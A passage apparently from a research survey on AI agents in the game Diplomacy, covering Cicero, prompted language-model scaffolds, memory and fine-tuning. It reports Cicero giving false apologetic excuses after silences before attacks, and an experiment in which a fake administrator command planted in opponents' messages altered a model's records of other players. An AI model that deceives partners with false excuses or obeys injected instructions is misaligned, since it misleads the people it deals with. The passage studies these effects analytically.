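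The type of message made no clear difference. Copies that could discuss only game actions finished with 0.2 more centers than those sending random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. The interval does allow for a useful gain, as large as 0.9 centers, or nearly a fifth of the average player's 4.9. Each talking copy also had only two partners who could reply, which limited what it could achieve by talking.

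Bakhtin and colleagues found a larger effect in their own simulations. Against six imitation agents, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it could not send messages. Since messages easily sway these agents, this drop greatly exaggerates the value of talking. In a better test, a version of Cicero that neither sent nor read messages played against six normal copies. It scored 10.5% (±1 point), compared with 14.3% for a normal Cicero in the same seat.

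Conversation was therefore worth nearly four points in those games. An imitation agent, which could talk but had no planner, scored 4.5% against six Ciceros, almost ten points below an even share. This suggests that planning mattered more than twice as much as conversation, at least among copies of Cicero. People might respond differently to a silent player, for example by leaving it alone or by agreeing with one another to attack it.

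In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) separated moves from messages differently, by using Cicero as an adviser. In 12 games with 41 people, players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random each turn. Suggested moves helped slightly, and getting both helped most. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. Cicero also played in these games and won eight.

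This pattern would make sense if Cicero's messages were useful mainly together with its plans. But the estimated effects were small, and people rarely used the suggested messages. Novices accepted 6.3% of them and experienced players 3.4%, although some people reworded a suggestion instead of accepting it. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves. Some players found Cicero's suggested moves shortsighted in complex positions because it did not take alliances into account.

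The most useful experiment would restrict Cicero's messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games, in which Cicero would mostly be limited to messages about moves, but there appears to be no published result. The existing evidence suggests that Cicero succeeded mainly because of its planning and that dialogue contributed less. The size of dialogue's contribution in games against people is unknown.

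### How expert players remember Cicero

Expert players who worked with Cicero remember its communication more favorably than one would expect from the persuasion rates. On Meta AI's page about the project, Andrew Goff, an expert who helped develop Cicero, praises its patience, focus and honesty. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra recalls that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. He considers this good strategy because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again.

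According to Zijlstra, Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided on a plan the player would dislike, for example before attacking them or when an ally had rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero. He attributes the silence to the filter for strategically harmful messages, which he remembers rejecting every candidate message. In the published design, that filter discards only the three worst of eight messages, so other filters or the network that decides when to write may also have contributed.

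Human players often become curt with people they are about to attack, so an experienced opponent could take Cicero's silence as a warning. But Cicero was good at repairing the relationship. If it still planned to work with the player, it often started the next turn by apologizing for not seeing their message in time and claiming that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. Cicero's intents covered only orders, so they didn't prevent it from giving this false excuse.

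Zijlstra says that the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person. The other player would often accept the move as an honest mistake and continue the alliance, while Cicero kept the better position it had gained. This is one expert's recollection, and nobody has counted how often it happened. But the persuasion measure could easily miss such a benefit of conversation, since the player might just continue with orders they had already planned.

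## How prompted models predict other players

Cicero and Diplodocus predict what human players will do using networks trained on tens of thousands of recorded games. A prompted model relies on expectations about human behavior learned from its pretraining text. That text may include histories of war, advice on negotiation, novels about betrayal and some writing on Diplomacy.

Researchers can check an anchor policy's probabilities against games left out of its training data. A language model's pretrained prior is harder to inspect because it is spread through the whole model, yields probabilities only when prompted, and can give different answers when the question is reworded. But it covers situations that are rare in game records, and it can draw on the reasons a player gives in a message. It probably lacks detailed knowledge of what ordinary players do with a particular fleet in a particular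 position, since few people write that down.

Scaffolds do not always use the prior. When Duffy and colleagues request orders, they ask the model to reason about its own moves but do not ask it to predict anyone else's. The prompt includes recent orders, messages and relationship labels, so the model can still make a prediction without being asked.

### Three tasks in one position

Suppose that on a fall turn, a German army in Burgundy is next to two empty French centers, Paris and Marseilles. France's only nearby army, in Gascony, can reach either. If both armies move to the same center, they block each other and France keeps both centers. If France guesses wrong, it loses the center Germany enters. Suppose also that losing Paris would lower France's expected score by 5 percentage points, and losing Marseilles would lower it by 3.

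France first has to estimate what Germany will do. For example, France might expect Germany to move to Marseilles with 50% probability, move to Paris with 40%, and not attack with 10%.

It then has to choose the best reply to that forecast. Covering Marseilles leaves Paris open, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 points, while covering Paris leaves Marseilles open, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. France should therefore cover Paris, even though Marseilles is the more likely target.

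But if Germany can work this out too, it will take Marseilles. To prevent that, France has to vary its moves unpredictably. If France covers Paris with probability *q*, it loses 5(1 − *q*) on average when Germany attacks Paris and 3*q* when Germany attacks Marseilles. These losses are equal when *q* = 5/8, so Germany then gains nothing by knowing *q*.

| France covers | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Expected loss if Germany anticipates France |
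|---|---|---|
| Marseilles | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Paris | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Paris 5/8 of the time, otherwise Marseilles | 1.7 | 1.9 |

A planner like piKL handles each of the three tasks with a separate calculation, although Cicero skips the mixing. A prompted model can do these tasks only in its written reasoning, and it can fail at any of them.

### Forecasting human orders

Ni and colleagues tested the first task by giving models a position from a human no-press game and one player's orders, then asking for the other six players' orders. They compared the answers with those of DipNet, the 2019 network that imitates human players, and with a baseline that always predicts a unit's most common order in past games. A unit is contested if its orders affect the same provinces as another player's unit.

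| Predictor | Correct orders, all units | Correct orders, contested units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| Most common order | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| DipNet | 45.9% | 43.0% |

Although DipNet plays weakly, it predicted more than twice as many orders correctly as GPT-6 Sol in games that DipNet had not trained on. GPT-6 Sol did no better than the baseline, which ignores the position. After a little fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, did much better than GPT-6 Sol.

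However, the test was difficult for the prompted models because, as in the board-prediction test, they had no map, no list of legal orders and little time to reason. They also saw only the current position. Showing a smaller fine-tuned model the three previous turns raised its accuracy from about 30% to 36%, so GPT-6 Sol might also have been more accurate if it had seen earlier turns.

Messages helped surprisingly little in games with negotiation. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.9% when it could read one player's messages from that turn. These figures are higher because they count turns with nothing to predict as correct. In 44% of cases there were no messages to read, and a player's conversations may reveal little about opponents who mainly deal with one another.

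No published study appears to compare a prompted model's forecasts with those of Cicero or Diplodocus. Ni and colleagues also scored only a single guess for each unit, whereas a planner needs probabilities. In the example above, the best single guess is that Germany will attack Marseilles, but if France relied on that guess, it would cover the wrong center.

In a fairer test, every predictor would get the same history, map and legal orders, and would estimate the probability of each plausible action in recent human games. A standard score for such forecasts is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened, with lower scores being better. If Germany moves to Paris, a forecast that gave the move 40% scores 0.92 and one that gave it 5% scores 3.00. The test should also include games between language models, because a policy learned from people may lose much of its advantage there.

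### Acting on a forecast

A model can correctly predict another player's move and still reply badly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game with a simple program that alternated between two options, as people often do in this game. Both players scored only if they chose the same option. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both chose one option and 7 when both chose the other.

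GPT-4 chose its preferred option every round, while its partner alternated. It scored 10 points every other round, for a total of 50, but would have scored 85 by alternating in step with its partner. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on. When it observed two other players in the same game, it recognized the pattern from the third round.

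The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate from the fifth round. They also had 195 people each play against one of the two versions. In the coordination game, people matched choices more often and scored more points with the version that predicted first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better in a single round by betraying the other, people scored about the same with both versions.

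GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones often reason before answering without being told to. But in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar weakness in three somewhat newer open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the numbers inside each model. These estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked.

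The models used this information poorly. In repeated games with two options per player, a model would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best reply to its own internal estimate. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play.

Unlike Akata and colleagues, Sobotka and colleagues found no reliable gain from making the forecast explicit. Putting the models' internal estimates into the prompt changed their choices but did not consistently improve their payoffs. The games may explain the difference. The best reply to an alternating partner is to copy the predicted move, but in the later study the payoffs varied from game to game, so a model had to weigh probabilities against payoffs, as France does between Paris and Marseilles. Software can easily do that arithmetic, so a Diplomacy scaffold could ask the model for probabilities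 and calculate the reply itself. It would still need a way to value the resulting positions, as Cicero and Diplodocus learned to do through self-play.

Prompted models may also become slow to revise their predictions as a game goes on. The internal estimates in Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount after each early move, but too little after later ones. A Diplomacy model with the same weakness would be slow to detect that a long-standing ally had started to prepare an attack.

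Ni and colleagues' results suggest that errors in predicting opponents also make plans look better than they are. In one experiment, DipNet chose one power's orders while GPT-6 Sol predicted the other six players' orders and the resulting boards. A game counted as a success if the power had at least as many centers after ten phases as at the start. DipNet succeeded in 83.6% of the predicted games, compared with 65.0% of real games against six copies of itself. When the researchers replayed the orders from the predicted games in the real engine, only 39.8% succeeded. GPT-6 Sol's predictions were not too optimistic when it received all seven players' orders, so the overestimate seems to have come from predicting opponents who were too easy to beat.

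### Playing unpredictably

Language models can mix their moves poorly even though they choose their words partly at random. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small models played ten-round games with two options. A player who picks the first option with probability *p*, independently each round, switches options with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 91.7%. Both were mostly alternating, so an opponent who noticed could have predicted nearly every move.

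When the players could exchange a message before each round, the four models' average switching rate fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Steadier play often helps cooperation, but a player who nearly always repeats a move is easy to predict.

This is only indirect evidence about Diplomacy, because the models were small, nobody asked them to be unpredictable, and most of the games did not reward unpredictability. Still, the models of Sobotka and colleagues also tended to favor actions labeled with particular letters, which an opponent could exploit. A scaffold could avoid such habits by asking the model for probabilities and drawing the move with a random number generator. In the example, the model would only need to give the probability, 5/8.

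### Opponents with different habits

An anchor policy describes typical human players, but a prompted model may face other language models. These differ in style, so a forecast that suits one can be wrong for another. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between language models and classic programs such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lost them many points, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

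The models explained each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and in many of the explanations they discussed the opponent's likely strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning influenced the moves. The reasoning was sometimes flawed. In one example, a Gemini model noted that its opponent had betrayed it twice in three rounds, predicted more betrayals, and betrayed the opponent again. The opponent was a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, which betrays only after it has been betrayed. Gemini had provoked both betrayals but attributed them to the opponent's character. Diplomacy players can easily make the same mistake, because a neighbor's troops on the border may be a response to their own.

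Models can also misjudge opponents in a consistent direction. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which models forecast each other's next step every turn. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met. In Diplomacy, a player with that bias would leave too many centers unguarded. The steps had numerical values, with 175 for nuclear posturing and 850 for a strategic nuclear threat. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages mean little without a simple baseline, such as the error from assuming that the opponent will repeat its last step.

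### Did Kimi-K2 recognize stronger opponents?

Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bullied weak opponents but became "markedly restrained" against stronger ones. They suggest this reflects sophisticated opponent modeling but say the mechanism is unclear.

They illustrate the change with two cases. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless it pulled back two armies. Italy complied fully, but Kimi-K2 invaded anyway in spring 1908. In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey, and o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although Duffy and colleagues think it could have defended itself. Two years later Russia took Turkey's last center, and the defeated Kimi-K2 even passed on information about Italy's plans.

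The two cases differ in the players' positions as well as the strength of the opponent. France already dominated its region, while Turkey was on the defensive. Duffy and colleagues also found that models generally write more aggressively when they have more units, so one would expect a change in tone from the positions alone. Or Kimi-K2 may have been giving in to o3's forceful messages. The published prompts identify the other players only by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to infer o3's strength from its moves and messages. Even if it did, handing over a home center was a poor reply.

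Critical State Analysis, the researchers' method of replaying a single turn many times, could separate these explanations. Kimi-K2 would play the same Turkish position repeatedly, with o3 writing Russia's messages in some replays and Devstral-Small in others, then do the same from a position in which Turkey is winning. If the restraint depended on the position, it should disappear when Turkey is winning, whoever wrote the messages. To separate the effect of o3's skill from that of its tone, another set of replays would keep the messages fixed and change only the record of Russia's past orders, from skillful to clumsy. If Kimi-K2 conceded less to the clumsy Russia, that would be good evidence that it was judging its opponent's strength.

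## Memory, relationship records and self-reflection in prompted players

To predict a neighbor, a player has to remember how that neighbor has behaved, but a language model retains nothing between calls. If a model writes a message promising Italy that it will attack Russia, and is then called again to write to Russia, the second call has no record of that promise unless the software includes it in the prompt.

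The simplest way to give a model memory is to paste the whole history into its prompt. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, a game can last 25 game years, with two negotiated turns a year and three rounds of messages per turn, or 150 rounds in all. If a power sends three messages and receives three in each round, at 60 words each, its correspondence totals 54,000 words. Many current models can read that much at once, but finding what matters in it is harder. Most models in the benchmark already made more errors as their prompts grew, and the correspondence consists of six private conversations that make full sense only when compared with one another. Scaffolds therefore give the model a short record of the past, and the model has written much of that record itself.

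### One turn in the scaffold

Suppose a model is playing France in spring 1903. The software first combines a description of the board, the list of legal orders and the results of recent turns. It then adds France's current goals, a label for its relationship with each other power, and the latest entries from a private diary.

The model then negotiates by returning a list of messages, each addressed to one power or to everyone. It is instructed to deal first with messages that need a reply. All seven models write at the same time, so England can't answer a French proposal until the next round at the earliest, and nobody can answer a proposal made in the last round. A model has 30 seconds to respond, and if it fails even after a retry, its power sends nothing. The rules published with Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the public version of the project, instead allow each power up to five messages in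 a negotiation phase.

After a round of negotiation, the software calls the model separately to update the records. The model receives the new messages, the board, a summary of its diary, and its existing goals and labels. It returns new goals and labels, as well as the summary and statement of intent that its orders will depend on. The prompt includes an instruction to pass on anything important to its "future self".

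Finally, the model gets the order prompt, reasons about its moves and lists an order for each unit. The software retries invalid answers and substitutes holds if necessary. The engine resolves all the orders, and the results go into the history for the fall turn. The player called France is therefore a series of separate calls to one model, connected only by these records.

### What the diary can lose

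Suppose England agrees to leave the English Channel if France supports an English army into Belgium in the fall, provided that the German army is still in Holland. The model playing France might record this as "agreed to cooperate with England over Belgium", which leaves out the season, the unit and the condition. In the fall, France may then give the wrong support or none, and so break its promise without meaning to.

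The risk grows with time because the diary summary condenses older entries. If each rewrite preserved a given promise 90% of the time, the promise would survive six rewrites only 53% of the time. The model can also record mistakes. If it writes that England accepted a proposal when England had only asked about it, the model may not have the original message to check in later calls.

Cicero is less exposed to this problem because its dialogue model reads the conversation itself instead of a summary. A scaffold could get part of this benefit if its software stored each agreement as exact orders with a date and copied that record forward unchanged.

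It is unknown how often prompted models forget their promises. Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises, but their method does not separate the ones a model forgot from the ones it chose to break. The diaries could help distinguish them. Forgetting is a likely explanation if the promise is missing from the summary the model read before giving orders. If the summary includes the promise and the model planned to keep it, the failure has some other cause.

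### Labels from enemy to ally

The relationship labels are enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly and ally, which the researchers score from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). In the published version of Duffy and colleagues' paper, most labels are neutral in the first round of a game but move toward the extremes by the last. As models gain centers, they also give the other powers worse labels, except for Claude Opus 4. The other powers' labels for the leader stay closer to neutral.

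Some of this hostility is reasonable, since a leader should expect the others to join forces. But a hostile label can also help cause the hostility it describes. If Italy is listed as an enemy in France's records, France is likely to write to Italy in a hostile tone, Italy may respond by moving troops to the border, and France's next update will then confirm the label. Duffy and colleagues found that models wrote more aggressively when relationships were worse, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93 for three of the four models they examined. This pattern is consistent with such a cycle, but it would also appear if an attack on the board caused both the bad label and the angry messages.

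Two powers often label each other differently. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in more than 40% of its relationships, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one about 40% of the time. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model matched the other power's rating in 60% to 70% of cases. The scale combines several things, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. France might call Italy an ally because it expects Italy to keep its word, because it plans to help Italy, or because the two have signed a pact, even if France is about to break it. A planner would need to know which of these the label means.

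Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a bad label changes. They built a position in which every power considered Turkey an enemy, then gave Turkey one phase of negotiation to win the others over. Mistral-Small played the six other powers. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely improved the labels. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator command inserted into the messages succeeded 31%.

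Argument barely changed the labels, but text that looked like an instruction could change them. This is a weakness of having the same model read opponents' messages and write the records, since an opponent can influence what it records. But the experiment targeted only one small model and measured whether the label improved at all, so an army on Turkey's border might have attacked even after the label improved.

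### Richelieu

The most elaborate scaffold of this kind, Richelieu (Guan et al., 2024), adds explicit goals, judgments about other players' sincerity and a memory of earlier games without changing the model's parameters.

At each turn, Richelieu first assesses the other powers and what they seem to want. It then sets a sub-goal, a near-term aim that should help it win later, such as weakening the strongest power while others can still catch up. Next it searches its memory for similar situations, the sub-goals it chose in them, and how those turned out. In the reflection step, the model uses these examples to reconsider its current sub-goal.

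Richelieu bases its negotiation on the sub-goal. When a message arrives, the language model judges whether the sender is sincere, using its estimate of what the sender wants, before deciding how to reply. For example, if Russia promises Austria peace but would gain a lot by taking Galicia, Austria should be suspicious. Cicero's planner handles this problem numerically, by giving less weight to a promised action that would lower the speaker's score. Richelieu's language model makes the comparison in words, so it can use reasons that a list of orders can't express, but it may weigh them incorrectly.

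During self-play, Richelieu's software saves situations, sub-goals and an evaluation of what followed to the agent's memory. The paper *Richelieu* describes this as evolution without a human in the loop. Saved experience affects a later game only when the software retrieves it and adds it to the prompt, so if the memory were deleted, the model would play as it did before self-play.

This makes Richelieu hard to classify. It is a prompted model in that nobody adjusted its parameters, but it has practiced Diplomacy, and Duffy and colleagues count it among the systems that need game-specific training. Like DORA, it risks learning plans that work only because its copies play alike. A language model's knowledge of human writing should limit this risk, since the copies at least start from ordinary language and human ideas about alliances.

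Judging a sub-goal by its later results is also unreliable in a seven-player game. Suppose Austria decides to befriend Italy and gains three centers over the next two years. The friendship may have helped, or Turkey may have collapsed under an unrelated Russian attack. In either case, the memory will show that the sub-goal preceded a success.

### Did Richelieu beat Cicero?

Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu against Cicero with messages allowed. In each game, copies of Richelieu controlled three powers and copies of Cicero controlled the other four. Richelieu's main underlying model was GPT-4. Richelieu's players won 6.7% to 6.8% of the time and Cicero's won 6.0% to 6.1%. The researchers conclude from this that Richelieu was the stronger agent.

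The gap is too small to support that conclusion. According to the paper, which includes no margins of error, experiments typically ran for 1,000 rounds. If this comparison consisted of 1,000 games, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds of player would be about 0.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, about 0.7 points, roughly a quarter of the time. A gap of this size would need roughly 3,000 games to reach two standard errors.

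The Richelieu paper also does not specify how Cicero was set up, and Cicero's strength depends heavily on its planner. *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy, is more explicit. Its no-press experiments first compare the agents without search, to save time, and then include a separate comparison with Cicero using search. Without such details about the Richelieu tests, a reader can't tell whether Richelieu matched the version of Cicero that played in the human league or a weaker one.

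The mix of players also makes the result harder to interpret. Each Richelieu played alongside two other copies of itself, while each Cicero played alongside three. If copies of one agent cooperate unusually well, the effect on the result will depend on this split. Meta's one-against-six games show more clearly how an agent performs when none of the other players are copies of it.

The comparison included no human players, so even a clear win would not show that Richelieu plays better than Cicero against people. Cicero's predictions come from human games, and language models negotiate differently from people, so Cicero may have been less accurate against GPT-4 than it was in the league.

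The result suggests that the two agents were closely matched under these conditions. If the version of Cicero was strong, that is still impressive for a system without a network trained on human Diplomacy games.

### What Richelieu's parts contributed

Guan and colleagues tested the parts of the scaffold by adding them one at a time to a version that had none, ending with the experience from self-play. The bare version did much worse against Cicero than the complete one. Both used the same underlying model, so this is good evidence that the scaffold as a whole helped.

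Adding parts to an agent one after another gives weaker evidence about any single part. When the researchers add reflection to an agent that already has sub-goals, they measure what reflection contributes on top of sub-goals. Reflection might contribute nothing without them, or much more if the agent had no other way to plan. A part added late can also look unimportant because earlier parts already provide most of the same benefit. Removing one part at a time from the complete system would show whether each is still needed.

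Memory and reflection are especially hard to separate because the model reflects on what it retrieves. A useful control would give it the same number of examples from unrelated situations. If these helped as much as well-matched ones, the benefit would come from seeing more examples of play or from thinking longer, and retrieving well-matched examples would be unnecessary.

### Lessons that carry over between games

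In a newer experiment, stored lessons changed play without clearly improving it. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) reports on 61 games of a seven-player Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every seat. After each game, every agent reflected on what had happened and stored lessons for later games. Each lesson included a rough description of the situation and the model's own confidence in the advice.

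Before an agent gave orders, the software retrieved up to eight of its lessons, ranked by

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × confidence.

Relevance measures how many features the old and new situations share. If relevance, recency and confidence each run from 0 to 1, an old lesson with perfect relevance, a recency of 0.1 and full confidence scores 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73. A lesson from the latest game with half the relevance and the same confidence scores 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75, so it ranks higher. The formula does not measure whether following a lesson has ever improved a result, so a model that is very confident in a wrong lesson may keep seeing it until a newer one replaces it.

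Memory had its clearest effect on one invasion route, a single territory through which the state of Chu can reach two of the three home centers of its neighbor Qin. Chu invaded this way more often as games accumulated. The correlation between a game's place in the series and whether an invasion occurred was 0.68 in one series and 0.87 in another. The model and its instructions stayed the same from game to game, so the stored lessons are the most likely cause. Qin's agent also reflected on its games but apparently did not find a reliable defense, and it lost home centers to this attack more and more often.

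These results do not show that memory makes a player stronger on average. All seven agents had memory, so any agent that gained from it did so at the others' expense, and Chan did not run a series of full games without it. Memory may even make cooperation harder. Chan cites a study of seven models in four social dilemmas, in which longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

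Chan mainly studied the reflection that takes place before each move. The agent playing the small state of Han had to reflect on a passage from the I Ching (a Chinese divination text), a set of Tarot cards, a scrambled text or a generic prompt. In a separate test with 40 positions and no memory, the I Ching and Tarot prompts made the model's reasoning about a third longer than the generic prompt did, but they did not clearly change how often it ordered its units to hold. Han won none of the 41 main games, regardless of the prompt. Asking a model to think longer about its position is therefore not enough to improve its play, at least when the material it reflects on has little to do with the board.

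Chan also tested I Ching reflection before moves and between games separately. With only one of the two, the board froze in five or six of ten games, meaning that no center changed hands for three rounds. It never froze in the 11 games with generic prompts or the ten with both kinds of I Ching reflection. The games in each group came from a single series with shared memory, so they are not independent and the result may not repeat. But if the effects of two components can cancel each other out like this, adding components in a fixed order, as Guan and colleagues did, could mislead readers about what each one does.

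### A library of skills

An agent can store general procedures rather than lessons about particular games. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for Diplomacy and five other games. The software divides past games into segments and turns recurring patterns into written skills. One skill is for scouting borders and probing neighbors' intentions. Its entry lists when to use it, what steps to follow, and when to stop, for example if someone attacks a home center.

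This system also trains the parameters of the small model Qwen3-8B, so it is not a purely prompted player, but some of the comparisons isolate the stored skills. The opponents were copies of GPT-5.4:

| Player | Average centers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 2.64 ± 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, no skills | 2.75 ± 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned, first set of skills | 2.89 ± 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned, final set of skills | 2.65 ± 0.25 |
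| Reinforcement learning, no skills | 2.76 ± 0.19 |
| Reinforcement learning, first set of skills | 2.56 ± 0.22 |
| Complete system | 2.96 ± 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.70 ± 0.35 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and most of the differences among the Qwen versions could be due to chance. Adding the first set of skills seemed to help the fine-tuned model and hurt the one trained by reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues argue that skills help only when they match how the current model plays, so the skill library and the model have to develop together. The results in the table are consistent with this, but the margins are too wide to establish it for Diplomacy.

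In the number puzzle *2048*, the complete system raised Qwen3-8B's score from 131 to 1,589, above GPT-5.4's 1,127. The same method added only 0.32 centers in Diplomacy. A fixed procedure is easier to reuse in a puzzle that always responds in the same way than against six opponents who can change their plans. Wu and colleagues also note that their agent depends on short text summaries, and that mistakes in these can accumulate over a long game.

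Evidence from outside Diplomacy is somewhat more favorable to memory. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests EpicStar, an agent built on GPT-4o mini, in another strategy game. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the step that explores options using working memory or the step that combines different kinds of memory. But EpicStar's opponents were the game's built-in programs, which do not negotiate or treat a player worse because of past actions.

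### Which components matter

The best-supported change to a Diplomacy player's memory is removing old orders from the prompt, which Duffy and colleagues tested on Devstral-Small by replaying a single turn. They did not report what happens without the diary, the goals or the relationship labels, and no other published test appears to isolate these parts in a full game.

The same replay method could test the labels with little computation. The software would repeat one turn with Italy labeled an enemy, then an ally, then with no label, keeping all messages and positions the same. If France's orders stayed the same, the labels would have little use beyond describing the game for researchers. If the orders changed, researchers would still need to run full games to find out whether the labels improve results.

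### Better scaffold or better model?

A prompted player can improve through a better scaffold or a better model. With the same scaffold and opponents, average game scores in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for o3, so the model matters. Better instructions tripled Devstral-Small's wins without any change to the model. These two effects are measured on different scales, and neither comparison shows whether a good scaffold helps strong models as much as weak ones.

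Guan and colleagues ran their Richelieu scaffold with several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The results differed between models, but experience from self-play improved play with each, which suggests that the benefit of the memory was not specific to GPT-4. However, all of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models often do much of what the scaffold prompts for, such as setting a goal and reconsidering it before acting, without being prompted.

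In Wu and colleagues' Diplomacy games, the choice of model mattered far more than the stored skills. GPT-5.4 finished 2.06 centers ahead of the untrained Qwen3-8B, more than six times the gain from the complete system of skills and training. GPT-5.4's score was close to an even share of the 34 centers (4.9 per player), as one would expect when its opponents were copies of itself.

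## Training general language models on Diplomacy

Developers can also improve a player by training a general language model further on Diplomacy, through imitation or reinforcement learning. *DipLLM* describes an agent of the same name that learned the no-press game by imitation. The agent is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Good Start Labs, a company founded by makers of AI Diplomacy, has used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model for the full game.

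### Choosing orders one unit at a time

A player with many units has far too many possible sets of orders to compare, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds it to the prompt, and then moves on to the next unit. With an average of 26 possible orders per unit, this greatly reduces the number of options the model has to compare:

| Units | Complete sets of orders | Options when choosing unit by unit |
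|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,576 | 78 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 260 |
| 17 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 442 |

Seventeen is the most units a player can have without already having won.

In one of the paper's sample prompts, the model plays Turkey in spring 1905 and has already chosen orders for three of its four units. The army in Bulgaria and the fleet in the Aegean Sea will both support an attack on Greece by the fleet in the Ionian Sea. The prompt lists six candidate orders for the Ionian fleet. The attack has a strength of 3 if the model picks the move to Greece, but both supports are void if it picks any other order.

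Orders chosen in sequence can fit together as well as orders chosen jointly. Suppose France wants to drive a German army out of Burgundy, and a good policy has Marseilles attack with support from Gascony 50% of the time and Gascony attack with support from Marseilles 40% of the time. Otherwise the orders clash, with both armies attacking (6%) or both supporting (4%). Marseilles therefore attacks 56% of the time. When it does, Gascony should support it with a probability of 50/56, or 89%, which gives the original 50% (0.56 × 0.89). If the two orders were chosen independently, one army would support the other's attack only about half the time instead of 90%.

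The model has to predict its own later orders, which is difficult. In the Turkish example, it ordered two supports before choosing the move they were meant to support.

The researchers tested the method and the fine-tuning separately, with one copy of each version playing against six copies of DipNet, the network that imitates human players:

| Version of the model | Average score | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
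| All orders at once, no fine-tuning | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| All orders at once, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Unit by unit, no fine-tuning | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| Unit by unit, fine-tuned | 29.4% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning barely helped when the model had to write all its orders at once, but it tripled the score of the version that chose orders unit by unit. Changing only how the software prompted for orders raised the score of a model without fine-tuning from 0.2% to 9.9%, so part of DipLLM's success comes from its scaffold. The list of candidate orders in each prompt may also have contributed to this gain.

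### Learning to imitate a search

DipLLM's training examples came from specialized agents. The researchers had DipNet play games and, at each turn, ran 256 rounds of piKL, the human-regularized planning algorithm that Cicero also uses. DipNet served as the anchor policy, and a network previously trained by reinforcement learning estimated the value of the resulting positions. The software then converted each position to text and split each set of orders into one example per unit.

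Fine-tuning made the orders found by the search more likely, with more weight on those with higher values, so that the model could reproduce the search's results without running the search. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller number of added ones.

Calculating the exact value of one unit's order would require adding up every combination of orders for the units after it, so the researchers based each order's value on the complete set of orders it came from. A pointless hold therefore gets as much credit as a decisive attack in the same set, and the model needs many examples to learn the difference.

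The training did move the model toward its target. In one opening position, the search preferred to send the army in Munich to Silesia or the Ruhr. The untrained model rarely chose either move, and the fine-tuned model chose them much more often. (The paper says this was England's opening, but only Germany has an army in Munich at the start.)

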